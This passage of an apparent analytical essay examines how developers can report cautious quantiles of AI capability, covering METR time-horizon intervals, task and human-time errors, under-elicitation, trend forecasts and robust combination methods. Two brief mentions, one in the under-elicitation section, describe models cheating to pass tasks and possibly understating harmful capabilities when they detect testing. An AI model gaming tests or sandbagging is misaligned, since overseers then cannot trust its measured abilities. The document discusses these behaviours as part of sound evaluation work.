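A developer can use Bayes' rule to combine METR's estimate with its other evidence. Suppose the other evidence suggested that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about four hours, with a log standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer treated METR's estimate as a measurement with lognormal error as wide as the upper half of METR's interval. The combined estimate is then an average of the two in logarithms, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. The developer's 0.9 quantile would be 7.2 hours with the first suite and 7.1 hours with the second, whereas the bootstrap alone gives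 12.7 and 9.1. The close agreement is partly due to luck in the choice of numbers, but outside evidence generally reduces swings caused by a noisy test. However, the published quantile then depends on a judgement that outsiders can't reproduce from METR's data.

### What counts as a task

GPT-5's estimates changed differently. All its quantiles rose by more than half, and the new central estimate was at about the 0.89 quantile of the old distribution. This jump is bigger than it looks because the bootstrap describes how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the second suite's 228 tasks came from the first, 53 of them with a revised description or human time.

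METR lists both an old and a new estimate for seven models, and one of the new estimates fell outside its old interval. The horizon for a version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below the old lower bound of 4.0. One miss in seven is weak evidence against the intervals. METR's explanation is more informative because it suggests that the two suites measure slightly different quantities. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

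The bootstrap can't account for this, because it treats the suite as a random sample from a fixed population of tasks that nobody has defined. METR says it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. It tries to make the tasks fair to both people and models, but says this way of choosing them could still introduce selection bias. When METR applied the same method to visual computer use, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, a larger difference than any interval calculated from software tasks would include.

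Even within software, a small group of tasks can change the estimated horizon a lot. METR checked how its results changed when it left out the 34 tasks whose prompts and solutions are public. For most models the 50% horizon moved by 5% to 10%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from about twelve hours to about seven, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably genuine. A reader could reasonably prefer either figure.

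### Human times that nobody measured

The bootstrap also treats the length of each task as known. But people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. These long tasks have the most influence on the horizons of the best models, especially on their upper quantiles.

METR compared estimated and measured lengths for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three. With errors this large, the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, because a task listed at twenty hours is more likely to be a shorter task that someone overestimated than a longer one that someone underestimated.

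METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the estimated 50% horizon from about twelve hours to seven hours and 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and for the most capable models METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Another problem with the human times has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful attempts, so someone who gives up after ten hours doesn't count, even though the attempt suggests the task would take them longer than that. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections are similar in size, but there is no reason to expect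 them to cancel for any particular model.

ErnestScribbler also calculated that METR's intervals should be only 14% wider to reflect uncertainty in the human times, because independent errors mostly average out over many tasks. But ErnestScribbler found that an error shared by all the tasks would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if it were as large as the typical difference between two people.

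Such an error could arise if the people METR hired were consistently slower than the experts a reader has in mind. If a developer thinks a shared error of a factor of 1.5 is quite possible and treats that as one standard deviation, its 0.9 quantile for Opus 4.5 on the second suite rises from 9.1 hours to 11.3, while its central estimate stays the same.

### The shape of the curve

METR's logistic curve assumes that a model almost never fails very short tasks. When a model does fail some of them, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter, which usually raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though its record had only improved, because the fitted curve became steeper.

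Failures on longer tasks can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, and those few failures lowered the whole curve.

For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizon. Most of these results fall within the published intervals. Nguyen and Fithian's more flexible curve put some 50% horizons outside them, for older models with horizons between two and fifteen minutes. METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure that made curves too flat. Correcting it in March 2026 reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Both sets of figures for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 predate this correction.

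The choice of curve matters much more at an 80% success rate. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent Bayesian reanalysis, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then mean either the length at which the model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds in 80% of attempts on randomly chosen tasks of that length.

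Suppose a model has a 99% chance of success on each one-hour task in the easier half and a 50% chance on each in the harder half. Its average success rate is about 75%. But on a task midway between the two groups in difficulty, measured in log odds, its chance is 91%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because a chance of success can't go above 100%. At a 50% success rate, the effects balance and the two definitions agree.

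For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis put the 80% horizon at 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second. METR had reported about 15 minutes. The reanalysis concluded that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten, but researchers connected with METR disagreed. One pointed out that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, so the curve already reflects their mixture of difficulties. The reanalysis's author accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model that gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

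That explanation is plausible, since the reanalysis treated every human time as exact, and its author agreed that the 80% results depend heavily on prior assumptions. But two carefully built Bayesian models gave estimates on opposite sides of METR's figure, one of them off from it by more than a factor of ten. A developer that reported a quantile of an 80% horizon from the bootstrap alone would leave out what may be the largest source of uncertainty.

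### Errors that only go one way

Most of the errors discussed so far could make a horizon too long or too short, but under-elicitation can only make it too short. A model that completes a task honestly can do it, but a model that fails may have had the wrong tools, a poor prompt or too small a budget, rather than being unable to do the task.

METR tries to limit the problem. Before the main test, it runs each model on a separate small set of tasks to choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, and to fix spurious failures. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough tokens and looks for cases where the model cheated to get a passing score, which would inflate the measured horizon.

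The scaffold can still make a difference. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old one, which gave GPT-4o a horizon of 9.2 minutes instead of 6.0. But when METR tried the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, it found no significant improvement over its own scaffolds. AISI's sevenfold increase from a larger token budget suggests that the budget can matter much more than the scaffold.

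A model may also understate its harmful capabilities when it can tell that it is being tested, and better tools and bigger budgets would not necessarily fix that. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes it a research priority to develop evaluations that still work in such cases.

The bootstrap can't detect weak elicitation, because it only resamples runs that took place. If better elicitation would have turned a failure into a success, none of the resamples include that success. The interval therefore describes the horizon the testers elicited, and the model's full horizon is at least as long. Each quantile of the full horizon must be at least as high as the same quantile of the elicited horizon, whatever the shape of the distribution.

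The next table shows how much this could matter by giving the chance that the full horizon is above the reported 0.9 quantile, if the sampling distribution is lognormal and otherwise correct. The first column of results uses the log standard deviation for Opus 4.5 on the second suite, which is 0.42. The second column uses a more precise test.

| Full horizon divided by elicited horizon | Chance of exceeding the 0.9 quantile, spread 0.42 | Chance of exceeding it, spread 0.2 |
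|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.25 | 23% | 43% |
| 1.5 | 38% | 77% |
| 2 | 64% | 99% |

If testers elicited only half of the model's full horizon, the 0.9 quantile, which is meant to be too low one time in ten, would be too low about two times in three. Adding tasks would make this worse, because it would narrow the interval around the elicited horizon and lower the 0.9 quantile without changing the full horizon. A wide interval gives some accidental protection against under-elicitation, which a developer loses if it improves its test suite but not its elicitation.

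To report a 0.9 quantile of what the model can really do, the developer has to put a distribution on the missing factor and combine it with the sampling error. The test results don't give that distribution, so the developer would have to base it on experiments that vary the budget and the scaffold, or allow a margin.

### Running out of hard tasks

By early 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's suite, and the upper bounds rose again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. With the same approximation as before, the 0.9 quantile would be about 37 hours, although the suite had no task longer than 30 hours.

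According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least sixteen hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least sixteen hours long. Mythos Preview's central estimate and lower bound were higher than those of Opus 4.6, but its upper bound was 11 hours lower. A developer that ranked the two models by upper bound would have put them in the wrong order.

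METR needed harder tasks, and in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results on a new set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving on tasks with checkable answers, and that METR estimates some of the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should lower the upper bounds, as they did for Opus 4.5, but the bounds will then depend even more on how well METR can estimate the time people need, which is expensive to measure.

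The same update included work that requires judgement, and models did worse on it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. For a risk tier that concerns automated research, such as Anthropic's, a developer has to decide how to weigh the measured time horizon against these failures. An interval around the horizon does not include the developer's uncertainty about that decision.

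## Forecasts of models not yet built

A developer forecasting its next model's score has no test results from that model to resample, so it has to assume that some pattern in earlier models' results will continue. For example, models trained with more computing power, or compute, tend to score higher. A developer usually knows how much compute it plans to use, so if it also knew how much scores vary among models trained with the same amount, it could estimate a quantile of the next model's score.

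### Fitting a quantile to compute

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a high quantile of benchmark scores directly. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Zhang and colleagues ask how high models score after post-training, given the compute used in pretraining. Most of their data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that closed in March 2025 after testing thousands of models with downloadable weights. Its second version used six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, reasoning, general knowledge and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues also tested about 2,400 more models, released between April 2024 and March 2026.

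At each level of compute, they estimate the score that 98% of models fall at or below. They don't use the highest score because it tends to rise as people submit more models, and one odd model can determine it. For example, a small model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

They fit the quantile with a slightly smoothed pinball loss. If u is a model's score minus the value of the curve, the loss is

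(1/κ) ln(1 + e^(κu)) − (1 − τ)u

with τ = 0.98 and κ = 50. For scores well above the curve, the loss rises by 0.98 for each unit of distance, and for scores well below it, by 0.02. The smoothing replaces the sharp corner at u = 0 with a bend a few percentage points of score wide, which makes the calculation more stable. It also counts models just under the curve as partial exceedances, so the fitted curve probably lies a little above the true 0.98 quantile.

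The curve itself is a sigmoid, or S-shape:

y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here z is the logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. Zhang and colleagues don't allow β to be negative, so more compute never lowers the curve. With 10²⁴ computing operations, the fitted value is 83% on the instruction-following benchmark and 54% on the mathematics one.

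To test whether the curve holds for later models, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering one quarter each. They fitted the curve to the models from one period and measured its coverage in the next. The table shows the average gap between actual coverage and 98%, in percentage points, for the sigmoid and three alternatives.

| Method | Same period | Next period |
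|---|---|---|
| One score for all levels of compute | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| One score for each range of compute | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Taking compute into account reduces the error on later models from 3.6 points to 2.2. The sigmoid was already off by 1.8 points on the models used to fit it, so moving forward a quarter added only 0.4. Some of the remaining error is probably luck, since in a group of fifty models even a perfect curve would miss 98% coverage by about 1.5 points on average.

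On four of the six benchmarks, coverage stayed within two points of 98%. Because coverage can't exceed 100%, it could fail this test only by falling below 96%.

### What two points mean at level 0.98

A two-point shortfall in coverage, from 98% to 96%, doubles exceedances from 2% to 4%. It lowers the cost ratio that the curve suits from 49 to 24. At the median, the same shortfall would lower the ratio only from 1 to 0.92.

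The extra expected cost is modest, though. In the running example, with a median of ten hours and a log standard deviation of 0.8, the 0.98 quantile is 51.7 hours and the 0.96 quantile is 40.6. A developer with a cost ratio of 49 that reported 40.6 hours would have an expected cost about 8% higher than necessary. Drift of this size would matter more to a regulator that had been promised that the true value would exceed the reported one only 2% of the time.

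Mathematics was less stable. In the earliest test, too many of the next period's models scored above the curve, as they did to a lesser extent in instruction following. The curve fitted to early 2025 held up against newer models on most benchmarks, but several scored above it in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model that uses size and release date instead of compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it puts the 0.98 quantile in mathematics at 3% at the start of the data and 94% at the end. Even on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge benchmark where the curve passed the quarterly test, the figure rose from 15% to 52%, so a quantile that holds from one quarter to the next can still be badly wrong after two years.

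The test also does not show whether the curve extends to larger training runs, the case a leading developer cares about most. Zhang and colleagues checked coverage only at levels of compute that both periods had in common, so a developer planning its largest run yet would have to extrapolate.

Their quantile also describes variation across many developers' models, not one developer's uncertainty about its next model. About one in fifty submitted models should score above the 0.98 quantile curve. If a developer's models usually rank in the top few percent for their compute, that curve might be close to the median of the developer's predictive distribution. Reporting it as a cautiously high forecast would then understate the next model's score about half the time. To correct for this, the developer would need to know where its earlier models landed relative to the curve.

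### Back-testing the time-horizon trend

Forecasts of time horizons can be tested over a longer period and on frontier models. In March 2025 the best model had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, and METR reported that horizons had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would double 2.9 times in the next 20 months, reaching 7.2 hours in November 2026. By then, Kinniment and colleagues had found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

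Suppose a developer in March 2025 had used 7.2 hours as the median of a lognormal distribution. For its 0.9 quantile to reach 27 hours, the log standard deviation would have had to be

ln(27 / 7.2) / 1.28 ≈ 1.03

The table shows what narrower distributions would have implied.

| Log standard deviation | 0.9 quantile (hours) | Chance of 27 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.0 | 0.05% |
| 0.6 | 15.5 | 1.4% |
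| 0.8 | 20.1 | 4.9% |
| 1.03 | 27.0 | 10% |

One outcome above a 0.9 quantile proves little, since it should happen one time in ten. A forecaster who had used 0.8 could reasonably blame bad luck, unlike one who had used 0.4. The mean would have been too low in every row, because even in the widest distribution it is only 12 hours.

The developer had reason to widen the distribution upwards, but a log standard deviation of 1.03 also widens it downwards, for which there was much less reason. It puts the 0.1 quantile at 1.9 hours, less than one doubling in twenty months, and gives a 3% chance that the best horizon would end up below the one hour that models had already reached.

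A faster estimate was also available. According to Cotra, METR's 2025 paper calculated a doubling time of 118 days for models since 2024, as well as the 212 days for the whole record. At the faster pace, one hour would have grown to about 36 hours by November 2026. But the evidence for that pace was thin: *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, traces the possible speed-up to six data points.

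Suppose the developer had given the faster trend a 14% chance and the slower trend the rest, with a log standard deviation of 0.5 around each. Its 0.9 quantile would have been about 27 hours, its median 8 hours and its 0.1 quantile 4 hours. The developer could therefore have covered the outcome by giving some weight to a number METR had already published, without widening the whole distribution. But it is easy to pick the right alternative in hindsight. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow down again in 2026 or 2027, and a developer that gave this weight would have widened its distribution toward shorter time horizons instead.

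The 27-hour and one-hour horizons were measured on different tasks, which makes the comparison less exact. When METR last changed its tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. If the new tasks raised the latest figure by as much, the comparable horizon would be about 17 hours, and a log standard deviation of 0.69 would have been enough. If the new tasks lowered the figure, the original distribution would have needed a log standard deviation above 1.03.

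### How fast the trend has been

Forecasting is difficult partly because analysts have disagreed about how fast horizons have grown, as well as how fast they will grow. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. METR (2026) estimated the pace since 2023 twice, once with each of its test suites. The next table shows how long a one-hour horizon would become after twenty months at each pace.

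| Estimate | Doubling time | Horizon after 20 months (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 paper, whole record | 212 days | 7 |
| METR, since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 13 |
| ryan_greenblatt, 2025 only | 135 days | 23 |
| METR, since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 25 |
| METR's 2025 paper, since 2024 | 118 days | 36 |
| Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 47 |

Small differences in the doubling time become large differences in the forecast. METR's change of tasks alone moved the forecast from 13 hours to 25, because the new suite lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. Errors in the human times seem to matter less here, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that different ways of handling these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10%, even though a shared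 error could more than double or halve the horizons. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, for instance if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check for that.

Progress also seems to have sped up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. On the fourth, it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results in training. A developer whose risk tier concerns biology therefore shouldn't assume that the faster trend applies to biology.

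Fithian found that task difficulty stays flat between two and thirty minutes, so the best models could extend their horizons within that range without becoming much more capable. They had left that range by March 2025, and horizons should then have become harder to extend. This makes it more surprising that horizons doubled faster afterward.

A developer should also be careful about borrowing the industry's trend. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the best scores on Epoch AI's general capability index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.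 If so, a forecaster who fitted a line to Anthropic's models alone in mid-2025 would have found a steady trend just before it sped up, even though OpenAI's models had already shown a similar change.

### Faster-falling pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that seem to show a much sharper break. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before any post-training, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a shared yardstick for developers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

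A forecaster who extended the earlier line from February would have expected a fall of about 0.017 by November. The later line gives a fall of 0.117. No reasonable error band around such a flat trend would have included the larger fall unless the forecaster had allowed for the trend itself to change.

It is less clear what the break means for capability. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the fall is catching up, and a forecaster who extended the new line would predict too much progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models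 on only a small amount of text.

The same data show that loss alone can be misleading. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. A capability forecast based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, the company's chief scientist writes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

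The break in the loss trend may also not carry over to finished models' capabilities. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note that proposes an explanation for why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices, ECI and MCI, did not. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer. If that is right, two models with the same loss can have quite different capabilities, so a developer needs a distribution for the gain from extra output as well as a forecast of loss.

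A developer knows more about its next model than outsiders do, since it can watch the loss during training, but its forecasts can still be uncertain. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside forecasters can't assess it themselves.

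### One forecaster's record

Forecasters have not always underestimated progress. Going into 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but the very large jump those arguments suggested had not happened.

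Cotra came to think that the next forecast erred in the opposite direction. On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 0.2 quantile of 15 and a 0.8 quantile of 40. Weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours, after correcting an initial figure of 14.5. That was half of Cotra's median, with ten months of the year left. Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would be above 100 hours by December.

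Cotra's explanation concerns how the median was calculated, not any new discovery about AI. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and added a little in case the trend had sped up. Starting from five hours, the 118-day doubling time in METR's 2025 paper would have given 43 hours, and 2025's pace of a doubling every three and a half months would have given 54. Cotra had also counted the months from January instead of from November 2025, when the model with the five-hour horizon came out.

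If the January forecast was roughly lognormal, it gave a horizon above 100 hours about a 1% chance. Cotra's central guess rose above 100 hours within weeks, so either the January distribution was far too narrow or Cotra overreacted to one model. The published measurements so far are closer to the January forecast. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is close to the original median. Another six weeks at their doubling time would bring it to about 35 hours, still below the 0.8 quantile. But they used new tasks, and Cotra had warned that METR might struggle to build tasks hard enough to measure the true horizon by then, so the higher guess could still be right about abilities that nobody has managed to test.

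The quantiles of the January forecast imply a log standard deviation of about 0.6 at eleven and a half months ahead. If a forecaster is mainly unsure about the pace, the error in log hours grows in proportion to the time ahead, because a wrong doubling rate adds the same error every month. The standard deviation at twenty months would then be about 1.0, almost exactly the width that the March 2025 forecast needed.

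## Choosing a figure when the distribution is in doubt

Someone had to choose the spreads for both Cotra's January forecast and the March 2025 trend line. A developer that doubts its spread can still report a cautious figure, but the method depends on what it trusts. It may trust its mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, it may think that one of two trends is right without knowing which, or it may trust only its record of past errors.

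### Trusting only the mean and standard deviation

Scarf worked out the first case in 1958, in *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*. A shop knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand and nothing else. For each possible order, Scarf found the distribution with that mean and standard deviation that would make the expected cost highest, then chose the order for which this worst cost is lowest. If r is the cost ratio, the answer is

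μ + (σ/2)(√r − 1/√r)

The proof needs only a bound on the expected understatement, which *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) also takes as its starting point. If the developer reports a and the truth is Y, the understatement max(Y − a, 0) is half the sum of |Y − a| and Y − a. The average of Y − a is μ − a. The average of |Y − a| can't be more than the square root of the average of (Y − a)², which is √(σ² + (a − μ)²). The expected understatement is therefore at most

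½ (√(σ² + (a − μ)²) − (a − μ))

The expected overstatement always equals the expected understatement plus a − μ, so this also puts a ceiling on the total cost. Scarf's rule is to choose the value of a that makes this ceiling lowest. The cost reaches the ceiling when Y has only two possible values, one on each side of a and equally far from it.

In the running example, with a median of ten hours and a log standard deviation of 0.8, the mean is 13.8 hours and the standard deviation is 13.0. At a cost ratio of 9, Scarf's rule gives 31.2 hours. Among all distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the worst for that figure has a 90% chance of 9.4 hours and a 10% chance of 52.9, with an expected cost of 39.1. The 0.9 quantile, 27.9 hours, has a worst-case expected cost of 39.6, so it is almost as safe.

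### Why extreme quantiles depend on the tail

At a ratio of 9, Scarf's rule gives a figure 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, while the 0.9 quantile of a normal distribution is 1.28 above it. At a ratio of 99, Scarf's figure is 4.92 standard deviations above the mean and the normal 0.99 quantile is 2.33 above it. The table gives the figures in hours for the running example's mean and standard deviation.

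| Cost ratio | Normal quantile | Lognormal quantile | Scarf's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.7 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
| 9 | 30.5 | 27.9 | 31.2 |
| 99 | 44.1 | 64.3 | 78.0 |
| 999 | 54.1 | 118 | 220 |

In the second row it hardly matters which column the developer uses. If the truth is normal, Scarf's figure raises the expected cost by less than 1%, and if it is lognormal, by a little over 1%. Even with a power-law distribution, whose 0.9 quantile would be only 20.9 hours, the increase is less than a fifth. (A power law has a lower 0.9 quantile because rare, enormous values account for so much of its standard deviation that the rest of the distribution has to be narrow.)

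The choice matters much more at a ratio of 99. Assuming a normal distribution when the true one is lognormal makes a developer's loss 23% higher than necessary, and using Scarf's rule when the true distribution is normal makes it 85% higher. No developer has enough comparable past releases to determine the distribution from data.

Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, explain why Scarf's figure climbs so fast. It is also the ordinary cost-matched quantile of a heavy-tailed distribution, a Student t with two degrees of freedom, cut off at zero. Far out in the tail, doubling the distance from the mean only divides the probability by four. A developer that applies the rule at a ratio of 999 is therefore acting as if the probability of extreme horizons fell about this slowly.

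The rule is awkward for capability reports because, unlike a quantile, it depends on the choice of scale. Applied to log hours, it gives 29 hours at a ratio of 9, but at a ratio of 99 it gives 514 hours, compared with 78 when applied to hours directly. It can also be useless at low ratios. Das and colleagues show that if the quantity can't be negative and the level is low enough, the rule is to order nothing. In the running example this happens at any ratio below about 0.9, so the customer from earlier, whose ratio is 0.25, would have to assume that the model can do no work. If the lognormal forecast is right, that would cost the customer a third more than planning on 5.1 hours.

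Scarf's rule guards against every possible shape of the distribution, but its biggest weakness is that μ and σ have to be right. The narrowest version of the March 2025 forecast in the previous section had a mean of 7.8 hours and a standard deviation of 3.2. From these, the rule would have given 12 hours at a ratio of 9 and 24 hours at a ratio of 99, both below the 27 hours that METR eventually measured.

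### Mixing rival trends

A developer that isn't sure which trend will continue can give each one a probability. For example, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the time horizon doubles every seven months, while Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months. Over a year, the slower trend multiplies the time horizon by 3.3 and the faster one by 10.1. If the log of each growth factor has a standard deviation of 0.5, the 0.9 quantiles are about 6 and 19.

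The developer can mix the two trends with equal weight by averaging their probabilities of growth at or below each possible factor. At a factor of 15.4, the probability is 99.9% under the slower trend and 80% under the faster one. These average to 90%, so the mixture's 0.9 quantile is about 15.

Averaging the two quantiles would give 12.7, and under the mixture, growth has a 16% chance of exceeding that. Averaging their logarithms and converting back would give 10.9, which growth has a 22% chance of exceeding. The mixture's quantile is the same on either scale.

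| Chance of the faster trend | 0.9 quantile of the mixture | Average of the two 0.9 quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| 25% | 11.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| 75% | 17.6 | 15.9 |

The weights are a judgement, and they matter most when the faster trend seems unlikely. Raising its chance from 10% to 25% raises the mixture's quantile by almost half, while raising it from 50% to 75% adds only a seventh. At higher quantile levels, even an improbable trend can determine the figure to report. With a cost ratio of 99 and a 10% chance of the faster trend, the developer should report a factor of 19, compared with 10.5 if it ignored that trend.

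Epidemiologists face the same choice between mixing and averaging when they combine models of an outbreak. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) argue that the choice should depend on why the forecasts differ. Mixing treats each forecast as a different way the future could go, so it keeps their disagreement in the result as real uncertainty. Averaging quantiles cancels the disagreement out as error, because it treats each forecast as a noisy estimate of one underlying distribution. For two normal forecasts with means of 100 and 120 and standard deviations of 10 and 5 respectively, averaging gives a bell curve centred on 110, while mixing gives a curve with two peaks.

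By that test, a developer should mix the seven-month and 3.6-month trends, since growth either continues at the faster pace or it doesn't. Averaging is more reasonable for the previous section's estimates of 131 and 135 days, which could easily be noisy estimates of the same pace.

Forecasters disagree about whether averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities works better in practice. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution, which can be an advantage. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) notes that averaging the probabilities from several well-calibrated forecasts produces a distribution that is too wide. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Busetti found that averaging quantiles beat averaging probabilities when the individual forecasts had large biases.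 But in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) tested averaged quantiles on data from 49 studies of expert judgement and rejected their statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of them.

These results are compatible if the best way to combine forecasts depends on how overconfident the individual forecasters are. Howerton and colleagues point out that mixing can improve calibration when each forecast is too narrow, because disagreement between the forecasts widens the combined one. Forecasts of AI progress have probably been too narrow more often than too wide, which favours mixing, though the record is short.

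Mixing still assumes that the developer has listed the right trends, and it doesn't give the intended coverage under either one. If the faster trend holds, growth has a 20% chance of exceeding the reported factor of 15.4, which is twice the intended rate. If the slower trend holds, the chance is about one in a thousand.

### Adjusting the level after each outcome

A forecaster with a long record does not need a model of the trend. With conformal prediction, the forecaster finds the size that 90% of past forecast errors stayed below and adds that amount to the next forecast. This gives the right coverage if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. Errors made after a trend speeds up are not exchangeable with earlier ones.

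Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by changing the level as results come in. For a forecaster who wants 90% coverage, the one-sided version of their rule is

new level = old level + γ × (miss − 0.1)

where miss is 1 after an exceedance and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. In their experiments γ is 0.005. An exceedance then raises the level by 0.0045, from 0.9 to 0.9045 for example, and every other outcome lowers it by 0.0005. The level stays put on average only if one outcome in ten is an exceedance.

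Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run exceedance rate converges to 10% however the data behave, even if the trend keeps changing. The proof relies on the level staying close to the range from 0 to 1. Once the level rises above 1, the method reports infinity, which no outcome can exceed, so the level must fall. The level must likewise rise once it drops below 0, because the method then reports minus infinity and every outcome is an exceedance. Each exceedance beyond the intended number raises the level by γ, and the level's range is only slightly wider than 1, so the surplus can never be larger than about 1/γ. With a starting level of 0.9 and γ = 0.005, the exact limit is 181 exceedances too many or too few.

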